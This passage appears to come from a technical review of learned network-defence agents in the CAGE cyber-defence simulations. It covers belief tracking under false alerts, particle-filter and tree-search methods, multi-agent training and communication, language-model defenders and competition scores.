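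In a simpler version of the same network, without users, lowering the detection rate from 95% to 50% reduced each team's score by only about three points. The two comparisons used somewhat different rules, and the paper doesn't report how often the user triggered false alerts, so the numbers can't be compared exactly. Still, missing half the attacker's moves lowered scores much less than having an innocent user on the network, which is consistent with Axelsson's arithmetic.

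It is also unclear how much learned defenders respond to the attacker at all. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues trained several kinds of CAGE 4 team and found no meaningful or consistent correlation between what the attacker was doing and how the defenders reacted. When they sorted the defenders' actions by how far the attacker had got on a machine, they did find milder actions such as Analyse early on and stronger ones after a break-in. Yet the defenders often went on analysing machines the attacker already fully controlled. For the analysis, Rigoni and colleagues had also barred the defenders from choosing to do nothing, which would make any defender look busier and less discriminating than it is. Training on alerts this weak would be expected to produce a policy that partly ignores them, though the study didn't test that explanation.

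### What a wrong guess costs

A defender that can't be sure whether a user is an attacker can act on weak evidence and interrupt more innocent users, or wait for strong evidence and give intruders more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, describes this dilemma for human-run systems, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies as a compromise.

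The CAGE 4 penalties allow a rough estimate of when a defender should restore a suspect machine. Restoring takes five steps, and the machine's user would have tried to act in about two thirds of them. At headquarters, where each failure loses one point, the penalty for a needless restore is about 3.3 points. If p is the probability that the restore will help and L is the loss it would prevent, restoring is worthwhile only when p · L is greater than 3.3. At the 3% estimated above for a slow scan in a full, busy zone, L would have to be at least 110 points. Singh and colleagues' best team lost about 130 in an entire episode. At 9%, L would still have to be about 39. The actual thresholds would be higher, because this estimate assumes that a scan means an intruder is already on the machine.

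The point at which restoring a suspicious machine is worthwhile changes during an episode. While Operational Zone A's mission is active, defenders lose 10 points for each piece of local work that fails there, so they lose nearly 17 for needlessly restoring one user's machine. They lose 10 each time the attacker carries out Impact in that zone. One needless restore therefore does more harm than one Impact, though an attacker left alone can carry out Impact again.

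Closing a link can also lose the defender points. The attacker always has a base in the contractor's network, so the obvious precaution is to cut that network off. But in the opening phase, the defender loses five points each time a contractor's user fails to reach a service, the highest such penalty in the table for that phase. Once either mission starts, the penalty falls to zero. A defender that has learned the rules could sensibly leave the link open at first and close it once a mission starts, without having seen any sign of the attacker.

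Responding to false alerts also takes time, even when no user notices. Analysing a machine after each of 80 false alerts would take 160 steps, about a third of the episode. Restoring a machine after each would take 400 steps, during which the defender could do almost nothing else. In a zone of six users, analysing would take 40 steps and restoring 100, so responding to every alert might be tolerable in a small zone even though it is hopeless in a crowded one.

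Better evidence relaxes the trade-off, and decoys are the easiest way to get it. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a small simulation in a different setting, where an attacker tries to break into a server by hiding a flood of requests among those of normal users. The defender can slow traffic, close ports or set traps, and loses 8 points for blocking a normal request. With traps disabled, it could still hold the attacker off, but only by slowing traffic aggressively, which hurt more users. With traps set to trigger 60% of the time, the attacker succeeded much less often and the defender's losses stayed moderate. The paper describes these differences without giving exact success rates, so it is supporting evidence at most.

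People still seem to handle the trade-off better than programs do. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a network of virtual machines, and every agent dealt with false positives worse than human operators did.

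## How does a defender infer what it cannot see?

A single alert in CAGE 4 is usually weak evidence, but a defender with memory can combine many of them. Two alerts from one machine within a few steps are much stronger evidence of an intruder than either alone, and a long period without alerts afterwards makes an intruder somewhat less likely. A defender can combine this evidence exactly by keeping a belief state and updating it after each observation. Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* that a POMDP is equivalent to a problem in which the belief is the state and the agent observes it fully. A defender with the correct belief therefore doesn't need the logs it was computed from.

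### One machine, three observations

Let b(s) be the probability that the defender gives to state s. After it takes action a and receives observation o, its new belief in state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / η

where η is the total of the numerator over all s′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where the network has probably moved since the last step. The factor O then weights each possibility by how well it explains what the sensors reported.

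Take a single machine that is either clean or compromised. Suppose the defender starts with a 1% belief that it is compromised, and that a clean machine has a 1% chance of becoming compromised at each step. A sensor raises an alert on 25% of steps if the machine is compromised and on 1% if it is clean. (The example is invented, but CAGE 4 has the same two percentages for slow scans and users' actions.) Before the first reading, the belief rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. Then an alert arrives, and the belief becomes

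0.0199 × 0.25 / (0.0199 × 0.25 + 0.9801 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34.

| Step | Sensor | Belief before the reading | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 2 | Silence | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Alert | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The two alerts are identical, but the machine is probably clean after the first and almost certainly compromised after the second. A policy that uses only the latest observation must treat both alerts the same way. Restoring the machine after every alert would mean restoring a clean machine about two times in three at step 1, while ignoring alerts would leave an intruder in place about nine times in ten at step 3.

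Each alert multiplies the odds of a compromise by 25 (0.25 / 0.01), and each silent step multiplies them by about 0.76 (0.75 / 0.99), so it takes about twelve silent steps to cancel one alert. Under endless silence, the belief levels off at about 3% rather than falling to zero, because a new compromise is always possible. The defender's own actions affect the belief through P. A successful restore sets it to zero, and it starts to rise again at the next step.

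The factor of 25 for the second alert depends on false alerts being independent. This assumption is reasonable in CAGE 4, where user agents set them off at random. But a real clerk who copies files to the same colleague every morning will set off repeated alerts with one harmless cause, and a defender that multiplies by 25 each time will soon be certain of an intrusion that never happened.

### Too many states to track

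A network of K machines, each clean or compromised, has 2^K states. To update its belief, the defender sums over all the old states for every new state, so the work grows with the square of the number of states. The defender usually can't save work by tracking each machine separately, because an intruder on one machine endangers the others. In an example by Hammar and colleagues, a clean machine becomes compromised with probability 0.2 at each step, plus another 0.2 for every compromised neighbour, so an alert on one machine should also change the defender's belief about its neighbours.

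In CAGE 2, a defender cannot feasibly track the exact probability of every possible state. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, modelled 11 of the challenge's 13 machines as a POMDP. For each machine, the state records how far the attacker has got (seven levels), which services are running, including decoys, and which of them the attacker has scanned. That makes about 10^39 states. One exact update would take about 10^78 multiplications, and no computer could even store the probabilities.

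Choosing the best action for every possible belief is even harder. Hammar and colleagues could compute the exact optimum for their one-machine example, but found this impractical with more machines.

### BF-PPO, step by step

Le and Stadler's answer is a method called BF-PPO, short for Belief Filter Proximal Policy Optimisation. It replaces the list of probabilities with a limited number of complete guesses about the network, called particles. If 34% of the particles have the attacker on a given machine, the estimated belief for that machine is 0.34. At the start of an episode the defender knows the true state, so there is nothing to guess. At every later step the method does the following:

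1. It picks one of the previous step's particles at random and sets a copy of the simulator to that state.
2. It runs the defender's last action in the copy, where the simulated attacker also makes a move, and reads off the resulting observation.
3. If that observation matches the one the defender really received, it keeps the new state as a particle. If not, it throws the state away. This is rejection sampling.
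4. It repeats these steps until it has enough particles, then picks one of them at random and passes it to a neural network, which chooses the action.

The network trains with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

After the last step, the network's input doesn't include how sure the filter is. When the belief in a compromise is 0.34, the network receives a state with the attacker on that machine about a third of the time, and otherwise a state in which the machine is clean. The filter keeps the full set of particles for the next update, so the lost information affects only the choice of action, but the difference between 0.34 and 0.91 matters most for that choice. Le and Stadler mention using the most likely particle instead, which would also leave out the filter's uncertainty.

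BF-PPO was compared with CARDIFF, the top entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, which also uses PPO but has no model of the hidden state. The table gives the average score per episode, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Attacker | Steps | CARDIFF | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line (direct) | 30 | −3.41 | −3.42 |
| B-line (direct) | 50 | −6.41 | −6.24 |
| B-line (direct) | 100 | −13.76 | −12.82 |
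| Meander (exploring) | 30 | −5.64 | −4.22 |
| Meander (exploring) | 50 | −8.69 | −6.92 |
| Meander (exploring) | 100 | −16.6 | −11.56 |

Scores for 100-step episodes had a standard deviation of three to four points. Over 100 episodes, the gap of about one point against B-line could easily be due to chance, but the gap of five against Meander could not. This pattern makes sense because B-line takes nearly the same route every time, so a policy can learn to infer its likely position from very little evidence. Meander's route varies more, so a defender gains more by working out where it has been.

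### What the filter has to know already

Step 2 simulates the attacker with the same script that the defender is fighting. The filter therefore starts with an exact model of how its opponent chooses each move, which no real defender has. Le and Stadler also trained a separate policy against each attacker, so BF-PPO never had to identify which one it faced.

An attacker that departs from the script might cause an observation that the script can never produce. The published procedure keeps drawing samples until it has enough matches, so it would never finish. Alternatively, the attacker's behaviour might match a different point in the script, and the filter would then assign high probability to the wrong state. Even when the attacker follows the script, rare observations require many simulated runs. If one run in a thousand reproduces what the defender saw, each particle takes about a thousand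 runs.

The observation model is also easier for the defender than CAGE 4's. Unless the defender has just analysed a machine, an alarm appears there only when the attacker has just tried to break in, so there are no false alarms. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from break-ins that the sensors miss, because these look like scans. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) models the same challenge but lets legitimate clients affect what the defender observes. Under either model, a good score on CAGE 2 is weak evidence that a filter can cope with the base-rate problem.

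A follow-up, *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), deals with some of this for a small industrial plant. OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical processes. An attacker who has got into the office network tries to take over one of three control-room computers and tamper with two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the defender sees only packet counts for different parts of the network. To find out what those counts look like, Le and Stadler built a replica of the plant in software containers, added the routine traffic of clients, operators and machines, and recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods, about 14 days in total.

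A full observation model would have needed an estimated 100 million measurements. In the simplified model, the counts for each period depend only on what the attacker does in that period. An intruder who does nothing therefore produces the same traffic as no intruder, so the defender can infer that someone is there only from what it saw earlier.

For each computer, the new version of BF-PPO gives the policy the share of 500 particles at each stage of compromise instead of a single sampled state. The policy can therefore distinguish a share of 0.34 from one of 0.91. Against all three attackers tested, it did better than policies that read the last observation or the last four, and came close to an idealised policy that sees the true state. This held on the replica as well as in the simulation, though costs on the replica were higher. Hiding the state from a defender thus seems to do little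 harm when the defender has a good model of its attacker and its sensors. However, the attacker's strategy is still built into the filter, and Le and Stadler did not test other attacks or layouts.

### Searching at every step

BF-PPO uses its belief to feed a policy that it trained beforehand. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler use theirs to plan. Their method, C-POMCP, also keeps particles, but it has no policy network to train for the benchmark. At every step it starts from the current particles and simulates thousands of possible futures, building a tree of actions and observations. It explores the branch with the highest value of

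Ĵ(h) + c · √(ln N(parent) / N(h))

where Ĵ(h) is the average reward of simulations that passed through branch h, N counts how often the search has visited a branch, and c sets how readily it tries neglected ones. When time runs out, it takes the action with the best average.

The tree is difficult to search because of its size, so the method uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables in the network affect which others, to discard actions that cannot be the best choice. In CAGE 2 it discards starting decoys that are already running, cleaning machines that the defender believes are clean, and analyzing or placing new decoys on machines that the defender believes are compromised. It also discards analysis on the last step of an episode, when there is no time left to use the result. This removes 90 to 95% of the tree.

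| Method | Training | Time per decision | B-line | Meander | Either, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF | 2,000 minutes | 0.0001 seconds | −13.69 | −17.16 | −15.28 |
| C-POMCP | None | 30 seconds | −13.32 | −16.05 | −14.68 |
| Same search, no pruning | None | 30 seconds | −29.51 | −44.27 | −36.89 |

The scores are for 100 steps. The lead over CARDIFF is small, and Hammar, Dhir and Stadler note that some of the differences aren't statistically significant. The effect of pruning is clear. In the last column, the attacker is B-line or Meander with equal probability. This model includes the attacker's strategy in the hidden state, so the filter can infer from its observations which script is running. The defender therefore only needs a list of possible attackers that includes the real one, whereas BF-PPO requires knowing which attacker it faces.

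Hammar, Dhir and Stadler prove that C-POMCP converges to an optimal strategy as the number of particles and the search time approach infinity. Thirty seconds of search seems too short to reach one, since BF-PPO scored −11.56 against Meander in Le and Stadler's test, about 4.5 points better than C-POMCP. CARDIFF's scores in the two papers are close enough to suggest that the tests are comparable.

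When the layout of the office and user subnets was shuffled before each episode, CARDIFF's score fell from about −14 to −429, while C-POMCP's stayed at −13.32. C-POMCP's score and its spread between runs are identical to those for the unshuffled network, as are those of the search without pruning. The shuffled and unshuffled figures probably come from the same runs. Reusing them would be legitimate if the method really ignores the layout within a zone, but it would not be a new test, so the evidence for CARDIFF's drop is stronger than the evidence for C-POMCP's stability. An operator would also need a simulator of the network to run the search, and would have to decide whether 30 seconds per decision is acceptable.

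Hammar, Li and colleagues tried a compromise between training and search. They group machines by zone, count a zone as compromised if any machine in it is, and round the beliefs about zones to a coarse grid, which makes the problem small enough to solve in advance. During operation, the defender improves on the stored solution by simulating a few steps ahead. This takes seconds and allows for changes in the network without retraining. They prove that the error is at most ε/(1 − α), where α is the discount factor and ε is the most that the true optimal cost varies among beliefs grouped together. The error is therefore small when the grouped beliefs have similar optimal costs. Their attacker also follows a fixed strategy, and someone has to update the model if that strategy changes.

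### When is a belief strong enough to act on?

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, study a defender with a single machine and a single drastic action, such as cutting off the network. They treat the decision as a stopping problem in which the defender watches alerts and login attempts, and at each step either continues or stops. They prove that some optimal policy stops as soon as the probability that an intrusion has started passes a fixed threshold α*. In the example above, any threshold between 0.34 and 0.91 leads the defender to wait through the first alert and act on the second.

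The previous section's estimate for restoring a machine in CAGE 4's headquarters gives a threshold of 3.3/L, where L is the loss the restore would prevent. The optimal threshold can be higher, because the estimate compares acting now only with never acting, and a defender can also wait for the next reading.

In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender has several stop actions, each with its own threshold for how strongly it should suspect an intrusion before acting. The thresholds rise as it uses up the actions, so it should act on fairly weak suspicion when it has many left and wait until it is more certain when it has only one.

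Thresholds of this kind depend on the belief, and the belief depends on how differently the sensors behave during an intrusion. A standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_o p₀(o) · ln(p₀(o) / p₁(o))

where p₀ is the distribution of a measurement without an intrusion and p₁ its distribution during one. It is zero if the two are identical. On each quiet day it gives the average amount by which one observation lowers the log-odds of an intrusion. Swapping p₀ and p₁ gives the average rise when an intruder is present. For the sensor in the example, that rise is 0.25 ln 25 + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.99), or about 0.6 per step. Getting from 1% to 90% takes a rise of 6.8, so the defender needs about eleven steps. In CAGE 4, the attacker's quiet route from a clerk's computer to a stopped server takes twelve.

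Researchers at KTH in Stockholm have measured this divergence on virtual copies of real infrastructure. The systems in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) and *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) each collected hundreds of metrics at every time step. In both, alerts from the intrusion detection system had the largest divergence, which made them the defender's most informative signal despite their faults.

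How informative alerts are depends on who is attacking. In the 2021 study with several stop actions, measurements over 21,000 time steps found that a novice's alerts were clearly distinguishable from normal operation, while those of skilled attackers mostly overlapped with it. A threshold policy is still optimal against a skilled attacker if the model is right, but the defender's belief will take much longer to reach the threshold.

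Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), collects much of this work. Hammar first attacks a replica of the system and records the alerts, then fits a model to them, and only then optimises the response. A proof of optimality applies to the fitted model, so it gives little assurance about the real system if the real alerts follow a different distribution.

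One threshold per machine isn't always enough, even with a good belief. Le and Stadler's plant study included a rule that resets a component when the expected cost of leaving it alone exceeds the cost of the reset. Their learned policy used the same kind of belief and did consistently better. The rule is based only on the current step, while the learned policy can account for what the attacker may do next.

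### Memory without a model

The methods so far require a simulator, a list of attackers or measured alert rates. A defender without these can still store past observations and learn through training what they mean. The simplest method stacks the last few observations into one long input. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), instead carries a small set of numbers from step to step and learns what to keep in them. In principle it can learn something close to a belief state. A transformer can use many earlier observations and learn which ones matter.

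The most careful comparison of these methods comes from the attacker's side. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) trained agents for penetration testing, in which authorized hackers look for weaknesses before hostile ones find them. Each agent had to gain full control of two important machines on a simulated network of five to eight machines, which changed in every episode. The agent saw only the result of its latest action, so if it scanned a machine and learned the operating system, the next observation no longer included that fact.

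They gave PPO five kinds of memory, from none at all to a transformer, and tuned each with the same budget of 250 trials. The winner was almost embarrassingly simple. It keeps a running table of everything seen so far, updated by

M_t = max(M_{t−1}, o_t)

for each entry, and passes the table to the policy beside the latest observation. This agent finished learning in about a million steps, against two million for the transformer and four million for the others. It was also the only one that behaved like a competent tester, scanning first and then choosing the exploit that fitted. The transformer agent skipped scanning and tried every exploit in turn. The LSTM needed almost twice as many steps as the best agents to finish the job.

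Simon and colleagues also trained the winning design on just four fixed networks. It scored about 195 on those four but failed badly on new ones, because it could memorise which action followed which observation. When trained on a new network in every episode, it scored about 167 on both familiar and unfamiliar networks. An agent can therefore use its memory to store either evidence or the training scenarios themselves, and a good score on a fixed network could come from either.

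Copying the winning table into a defender would be a mistake, because its entries can rise but never fall. That suits a penetration tester, which collects facts that stay true, such as which operating system a machine runs. But a defender using the table would treat a machine as suspicious forever after one false alert, even if it had restored the machine. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such tables become brittle when the network changes during an episode. A defender's memory of alerts has to fade when no new ones arrive and reset after a restore, and the belief update does both.

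There is less evidence on defenders. In Le and Stadler's plant, a policy given the last four observations tended to do slightly worse than one given only the latest, apparently because the longer input made learning harder without adding enough information. Singh and colleagues' CAGE 4 team kept old alerts in its observation, but they added other evidence at the same time, so the value of the memory alone is unclear.

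### Predicting the attacker's moves

A defender could also try to infer what the attacker just did. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, built a predictor that does this for CAGE 2. It takes as input two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them.

Training begins with two neural networks that learn together. One takes the situation before and after the attacker acts and produces a short code for the attacker's action. The other reconstructs the later situation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the code, so the code is useful only if it captures the part of the change that the defender didn't cause. A third network learns to produce the same codes, and a fourth translates them into a named action, a target machine and a subnet. The fourth needs examples labeled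 with the right answers, which Samaddar and colleagues took from inside the simulator.

| Attacker | Right about the machine | Right about the subnet |
|---|---|---|
| B-line | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Meander | 77.7% | 97.5% |
| Meander, switching to B-line partway | 83.8% | 95.9% |

Samaddar and colleagues did no extra training for the attacker that switches scripts. The figures for this attacker are encouraging, but the system already has predictors for both of the scripts it switches between. At each step the system chooses the predictor that matches the active defence policy. If it has no predictor for the attacker it faces, it records the events for later study. B-line is the easiest attacker to predict because it is nearly deterministic, so part of the 95% comes from knowing its script and would be lost against an unfamiliar attacker.

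The labels are a bigger obstacle, because on a real network nobody can supply 10,000 correctly labelled attacker moves for each opponent, though a security team could record its own staged attacks. The study also leaves using the predictions to train better defenders for future work, so it offers no evidence yet that a defender with this information loses fewer points. For now, the clearest use of the predictions is diagnosis. In 100 test episodes, B-line had full control of a machine on 903 of 10,000 steps and Meander on 82, and the predicted moves help to show which machines B-line went through.

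### When two attackers look the same

All these methods fail when an intruder has no effect on what the defender observes. If the sensors behave identically whether a machine is clean or holds a waiting intruder, O(o | s′, a) is the same for both states and cancels out of the belief update. The odds of compromise then stay at their prior value, adjusted only for the steady risk of new compromises. More memory, a larger network or a better search cannot help, because the observations do not distinguish the two states.

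The observation probability O(o | s′, a) depends on the defender's action a, so states that look the same after one action can produce different observations after another, such as Analyse or DeployDecoy in CAGE 4. A defender that plans with a correct belief will give up some immediate reward to take such an action when the resulting observation could change what it does next.

Hammar, Dhir and Stadler prove a related result, that a defender cannot learn what its countermeasures achieve from observation alone. They construct two versions of a one-machine network in which the attacker always has full control and the service always runs. The outcome depends on the attacker's control in one version and on the service in the other. The defender observes the same things in both, but restoring the machine changes the outcome only in the first. The defender must therefore either know how the system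 works or experiment.

Some intruders will leave no file that Analyse can find and touch no decoy. The defender then has only its prior to go on. In the worked example, a machine with a useless sensor has a 1% risk of compromise at each step, so 69 steps after a restore it is more likely than not to be compromised. A defender could therefore restore it on a schedule, without waiting for an alert, and accept the interruption to its user.

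## What changes when several defenders each see one part of the network?

The belief-based methods above assume one defender that receives every observation and takes every action. CAGE 4 has five defenders. TTCP justifies this in the rules by describing a scenario in which firewalls divide the military base into security zones and defenders have little bandwidth to communicate with each other. Four of the defenders guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the headquarters.

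The other reason is scale. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the challenge organisers' account by Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, argues that single defenders have worked but scale badly to large enterprise networks. A defender with one full zone can aim Analyse, Remove, Restore or DeployDecoy at any of 16 machines, open or close the link to any of eight other subnets, or choose Monitor or Sleep. That makes 82 options, and the headquarters defender has 242, counted the same way. A single program controlling all five defenders would have to choose from 82⁴ × 242 combinations at each step, or about 11 billion, whereas five separate policies have 570 options between them.

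Separate zones don't require separate defenders. Many organisations send logs from every zone to one place, where a central program could read them. CAGE 4 is designed to exclude this, so its results apply to networks where defenders are cut off from each other's data.

### Five defenders, one score

All five defenders receive the same reward, which adds up the points lost anywhere on the network. In the opening phase the team loses 5 points each time the attacker carries out Impact in the contractor's network, which no defender can watch or clean.

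A defender can also lose points for an attack in another defended zone. While Operational Zone A's mission is active, each Impact there takes 10 points from the whole team, including the defender of Operational Zone B. The communication policy never lets those two zones connect, so B's defender almost certainly had no part in the loss, and its observation contains no record of it.

Sharing one score makes learning slower. PPO and similar methods make an action more likely when the reward that follows is better than expected, and less likely when it is worse. If a defender analyses a quiet machine just as an attacker stops a server three zones away, training makes Analyse less likely, even though it didn't cause the loss. Such coincidences cancel out only over many episodes. If each of the five zones adds the same amount of independent random variation to the score, the shared score has five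 times the variance of one zone's score, and a defender needs about five times as many episodes to measure the effect of its own actions equally well.

Rewarding each defender only for its own zone would remove that noise but create a worse problem. An attacker that takes a machine in Restricted Zone A can go on to attack the headquarters. A defender scored only on Zone A would have little incentive to prevent this, and might leave open a link that its own users prefer to keep. The shared reward sets the right goal but is a poor measure of each defender's own performance.

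### Why nobody can compute the best team policy

A single defender can act optimally on its belief about the network, but the members of a team have no common belief to act on because they have seen different alerts. The best move for the headquarters defender may depend on what Zone A's defender has noticed and is about to do, which depends in turn on what that defender expects headquarters to do.

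In the early 2000s, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP with a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. This means that no algorithm can solve every such problem in a reasonable time, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the hardest cases, whether or not P equals NP.

A defender that acts for five steps, with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, can have 31 different observation histories. A policy must choose an action for each history, so there are 2³¹ policies, about two billion. Two such defenders have 2⁶² pairs of policies, or about 5 × 10¹⁸. These numbers grow with episode length, and a CAGE 4 episode lasts 500 steps.

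The theorem is about guaranteed optimal solutions to the worst cases, so a team can still find a good policy. But it means nobody can say how far the best CAGE 4 team is from the best possible one.

### Training together, acting apart

The simplest way to train a team is to let each defender learn independently from its own observations and treat its teammates as part of the environment. In the first section, averaging over a fixed attacker turned the game into a POMDP, and fixed teammates can be averaged over in the same way. But teammates that are still learning keep changing their behavior, so each defender has to adapt to a changing environment.

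The popular alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution. The simulator knows the full state of the network anyway, so training can use it, as long as the finished policies don't need it. Usually the critic receives the extra information. After each action, training compares what happened with what the critic expected:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward and V is the critic's estimate of future reward. A positive δ makes the action more likely. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and each policy runs on its own observations.

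Singh and colleagues trained two teams of defenders in CAGE 4, one with a critic that received the global state and one that learned from local observations alone. The first team did better during training, but in evaluation it lost 245.7 points per episode, while the second lost 179.8.

Xueguang Lyu, Andrea Baisero, Christopher Amato and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why this can happen. They showed that a critic that receives only the true state can push a policy in the wrong direction when the policy can't see that state. Even when the critic doesn't do this, it can make the policy's updates noisier.

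In an invented example, a machine is equally likely to be clean or compromised. The defender can wait, which loses no points, or use Analyse, which loses 1 point and reveals the machine's condition. It then either restores the machine, losing 3 points, or leaves it alone, losing 10 if it is compromised. A defender that waited should restore the machine and lose 3 points, since leaving it alone loses 5 on average. A defender that used Analyse needs to restore the machine only if it is compromised, so it loses 1 point plus half of 3, or 2.5 on average. Analyse is therefore the better choice.

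Now suppose the defender currently analyses half the time, and its critic receives only the machine's true condition. If the machine is compromised, the defender restores it whether or not it has analysed, and loses 3. If the machine is clean, the defender loses nothing when it has analysed and 3 when it hasn't, so the critic learns the average loss, 1.5.

| First move | True expected score | Score using the critic's estimate |
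|---|---|---|
| Analyse | −2.5 | −3.25 |
| Wait | −3 | −2.25 |

Training on these estimates leads the defender to stop analysing. Analyse changes what the defender knows without changing the machine. This critic's estimate depends only on the machine, so it includes the action's 1-point penalty but not the value of the information. The bias is therefore worst for the actions that a defender with poor visibility needs most.

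The usual fix is to give the critic the defender's own history along with the state, which Baisero and Amato proved removes the bias. Training can also rely more on the points lost later in the episode and less on the critic's forecast. PPO normally combines the lost points with the forecast, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

This accounts for a worse policy in CAGE 4, but not for one that is ahead in training and behind in evaluation, because the policy acts on its own observations in both. The result may also be partly due to chance. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, a team that represents the network as a graph, from three random starting points, using a repaired version of its released training code. The scores ranged from −190 to −317, a spread about twice the 66-point gap between the two critics. One pair of training runs could easily rank the critics wrongly, so the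 theory is a better reason than the scores to distrust a critic that receives only the state.

### What eight bits can carry

If the five defenders in CAGE 4 could share everything they saw instantly and without restriction, they would act as a single defender and the problem would be a POMDP. Instead, each can send only eight bits per step, though these get through even when a firewall blocks other traffic. The alert flags take up 32 bits for a single subnet and 96 for the headquarters, so a defender can't forward all its flags in one step.

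Singh and colleagues used seven of the bits to name a suspect machine. Three bits can identify any of the eight subnets that have machines, and four can identify any of up to 16 machines within a subnet. The messages improved the score only a little.

Only a machine's own defender can clean it, and that defender already has the machine's alerts, so a message about a compromised machine is useful when the evidence appears in another zone. For example, if a machine in Restricted Zone A touches a decoy at headquarters, the headquarters defender learns the address of a compromised machine that Zone A's defender may not know about. If the intruder is in the contractor's network, there is no defender to tell. An intruder that came in through a phishing email may not have crossed any zone boundary yet, so other defenders may have no evidence to share. The headquarters defender can also often respond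 without help by closing its own link to the zone in question.

KEEP came fifth out of 14 in the competition without using any messages, so a team can do fairly well without them, though they may still be useful.

Defenders can also learn what messages to send, as the DIAL teams of Contractor and colleagues did. During training, DIAL lets the one-bit messages take any numerical value, so the receiver's errors can flow back through the channel and adjust the sender. The DIAL teams lost fewer points than the QMIX teams, but the two methods differ in much more than their messages, so the gap doesn't show that communication helped. A fairer test would train the same team twice, once with the channel switched off.

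### Language models on the team

A language model can read a message in a format it was never trained on, which makes it a natural candidate for a team that also includes trained policies. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) connected several language models to CAGE 4 and designed a message that both kinds of defender could use. Five bits mark which defenders' areas suspicious activity has come from. Two bits give the worst thing the sender has found in its own area: nothing, a scan or attempted break-in, user access, or full control. The last bit shows whether the sender is busy with an earlier action.

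This format suits the problem better than naming a machine because the other defenders learn which links to worry about and can act on that. In one team, the language model defended the headquarters and trained policies defended the other four zones. The language model's explanations show that it used the messages, choosing to remove processes or block traffic after a teammate reported a compromise. It also misread messages, for instance by attributing agent 3's warning to agent 4.

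Castro and colleagues conclude that the models communicate effectively. Their experiments can't establish that, because they never ran the same team without messages.

The all-language-model team, which used GPT-4o-mini, lost about 2,547 points per episode on average across several types of attacker. A team of KEEP policies retrained to use the same messages lost 493. Against the attacker that concentrated on Impact, the language models did worse than no defenders at all. They also took 78 minutes, about 100 times as long as the trained team's 45 seconds.

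Several features of the setup held the models back:

- The prompt contained only the current observation and the last action, so a model had no record of earlier alerts. Trained policies without memory have the same handicap.
- The prompt warned that restoring a machine disrupts users, and the model in the mixed team avoided Restore. In CAGE 4, Remove can't evict an intruder with root access, so those intruders would have stayed.
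- The prompt offered no Sleep action. The simulator silently discards any order sent to a defender that is still busy, as Rice and colleagues point out. In one 500-step episode, 101 of the model's 499 explanations fell into a group about checking a decoy whose installation was still in progress.

The researchers left the scoring rules out of the prompt to see how the models would reason about a realistic incident. This put the language models at a disadvantage, because the trained policies had learned those rules throughout training. The researchers also ran only two episodes in each setting, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024. The experiment provides a good deal of evidence about how to build such a team, but very little about how well a current model would defend a network.

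### How the competition entries did

The organisers ran each entry for 100 episodes against the standard attacker and ranked the entries by mean score. Rice and colleagues give the final standings and the score for doing nothing. In the table, H-MARL Expert is a team of agents by Singh and colleagues that combines learned specialists with hand-written rules. They published its score separately from the competition.

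| Team | Mean score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | −113.81 | 1st of 14 |
| Runner-up | −118.46 | 2nd |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | Would have been 3rd |
| KEEP | −193.68 | 5th |
| No defence | −6,592.68 | Not entered |

Even the fifth-placed team avoided 97% of the losses that result from doing nothing. The top two teams' scores are 4.65 points apart. KEEP's 100-episode average has a standard error of about 6 points, and if the leaders' scores are similarly noisy, that gap is well within chance.

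None of the four teams ranked above KEEP released its code, and the leaderboard page gives only one number per entry, so the ranking can't settle whether hand-written rules beat learned policies. H-MARL Expert is the clearest evidence for rules, because it beat the version that had to learn which specialist to use. It seems easier for a person to write down when to investigate and when to repair than for a team of agents to learn this from a noisy shared score.

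Rules about individual machines seem to help less. Rice and colleagues gave a simple rule access to the true state, which no entrant could have had, and let it overrule KEEP. Whenever a defender was free and the attacker held one of its machines, the rule restored that machine. The score was 5.5 points worse than KEEP's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Knowing where the attacker was didn't help much because the rule always chose the most disruptive response available. It prevented some damage but ordered many more restores, and the simulator deducts a point for each.

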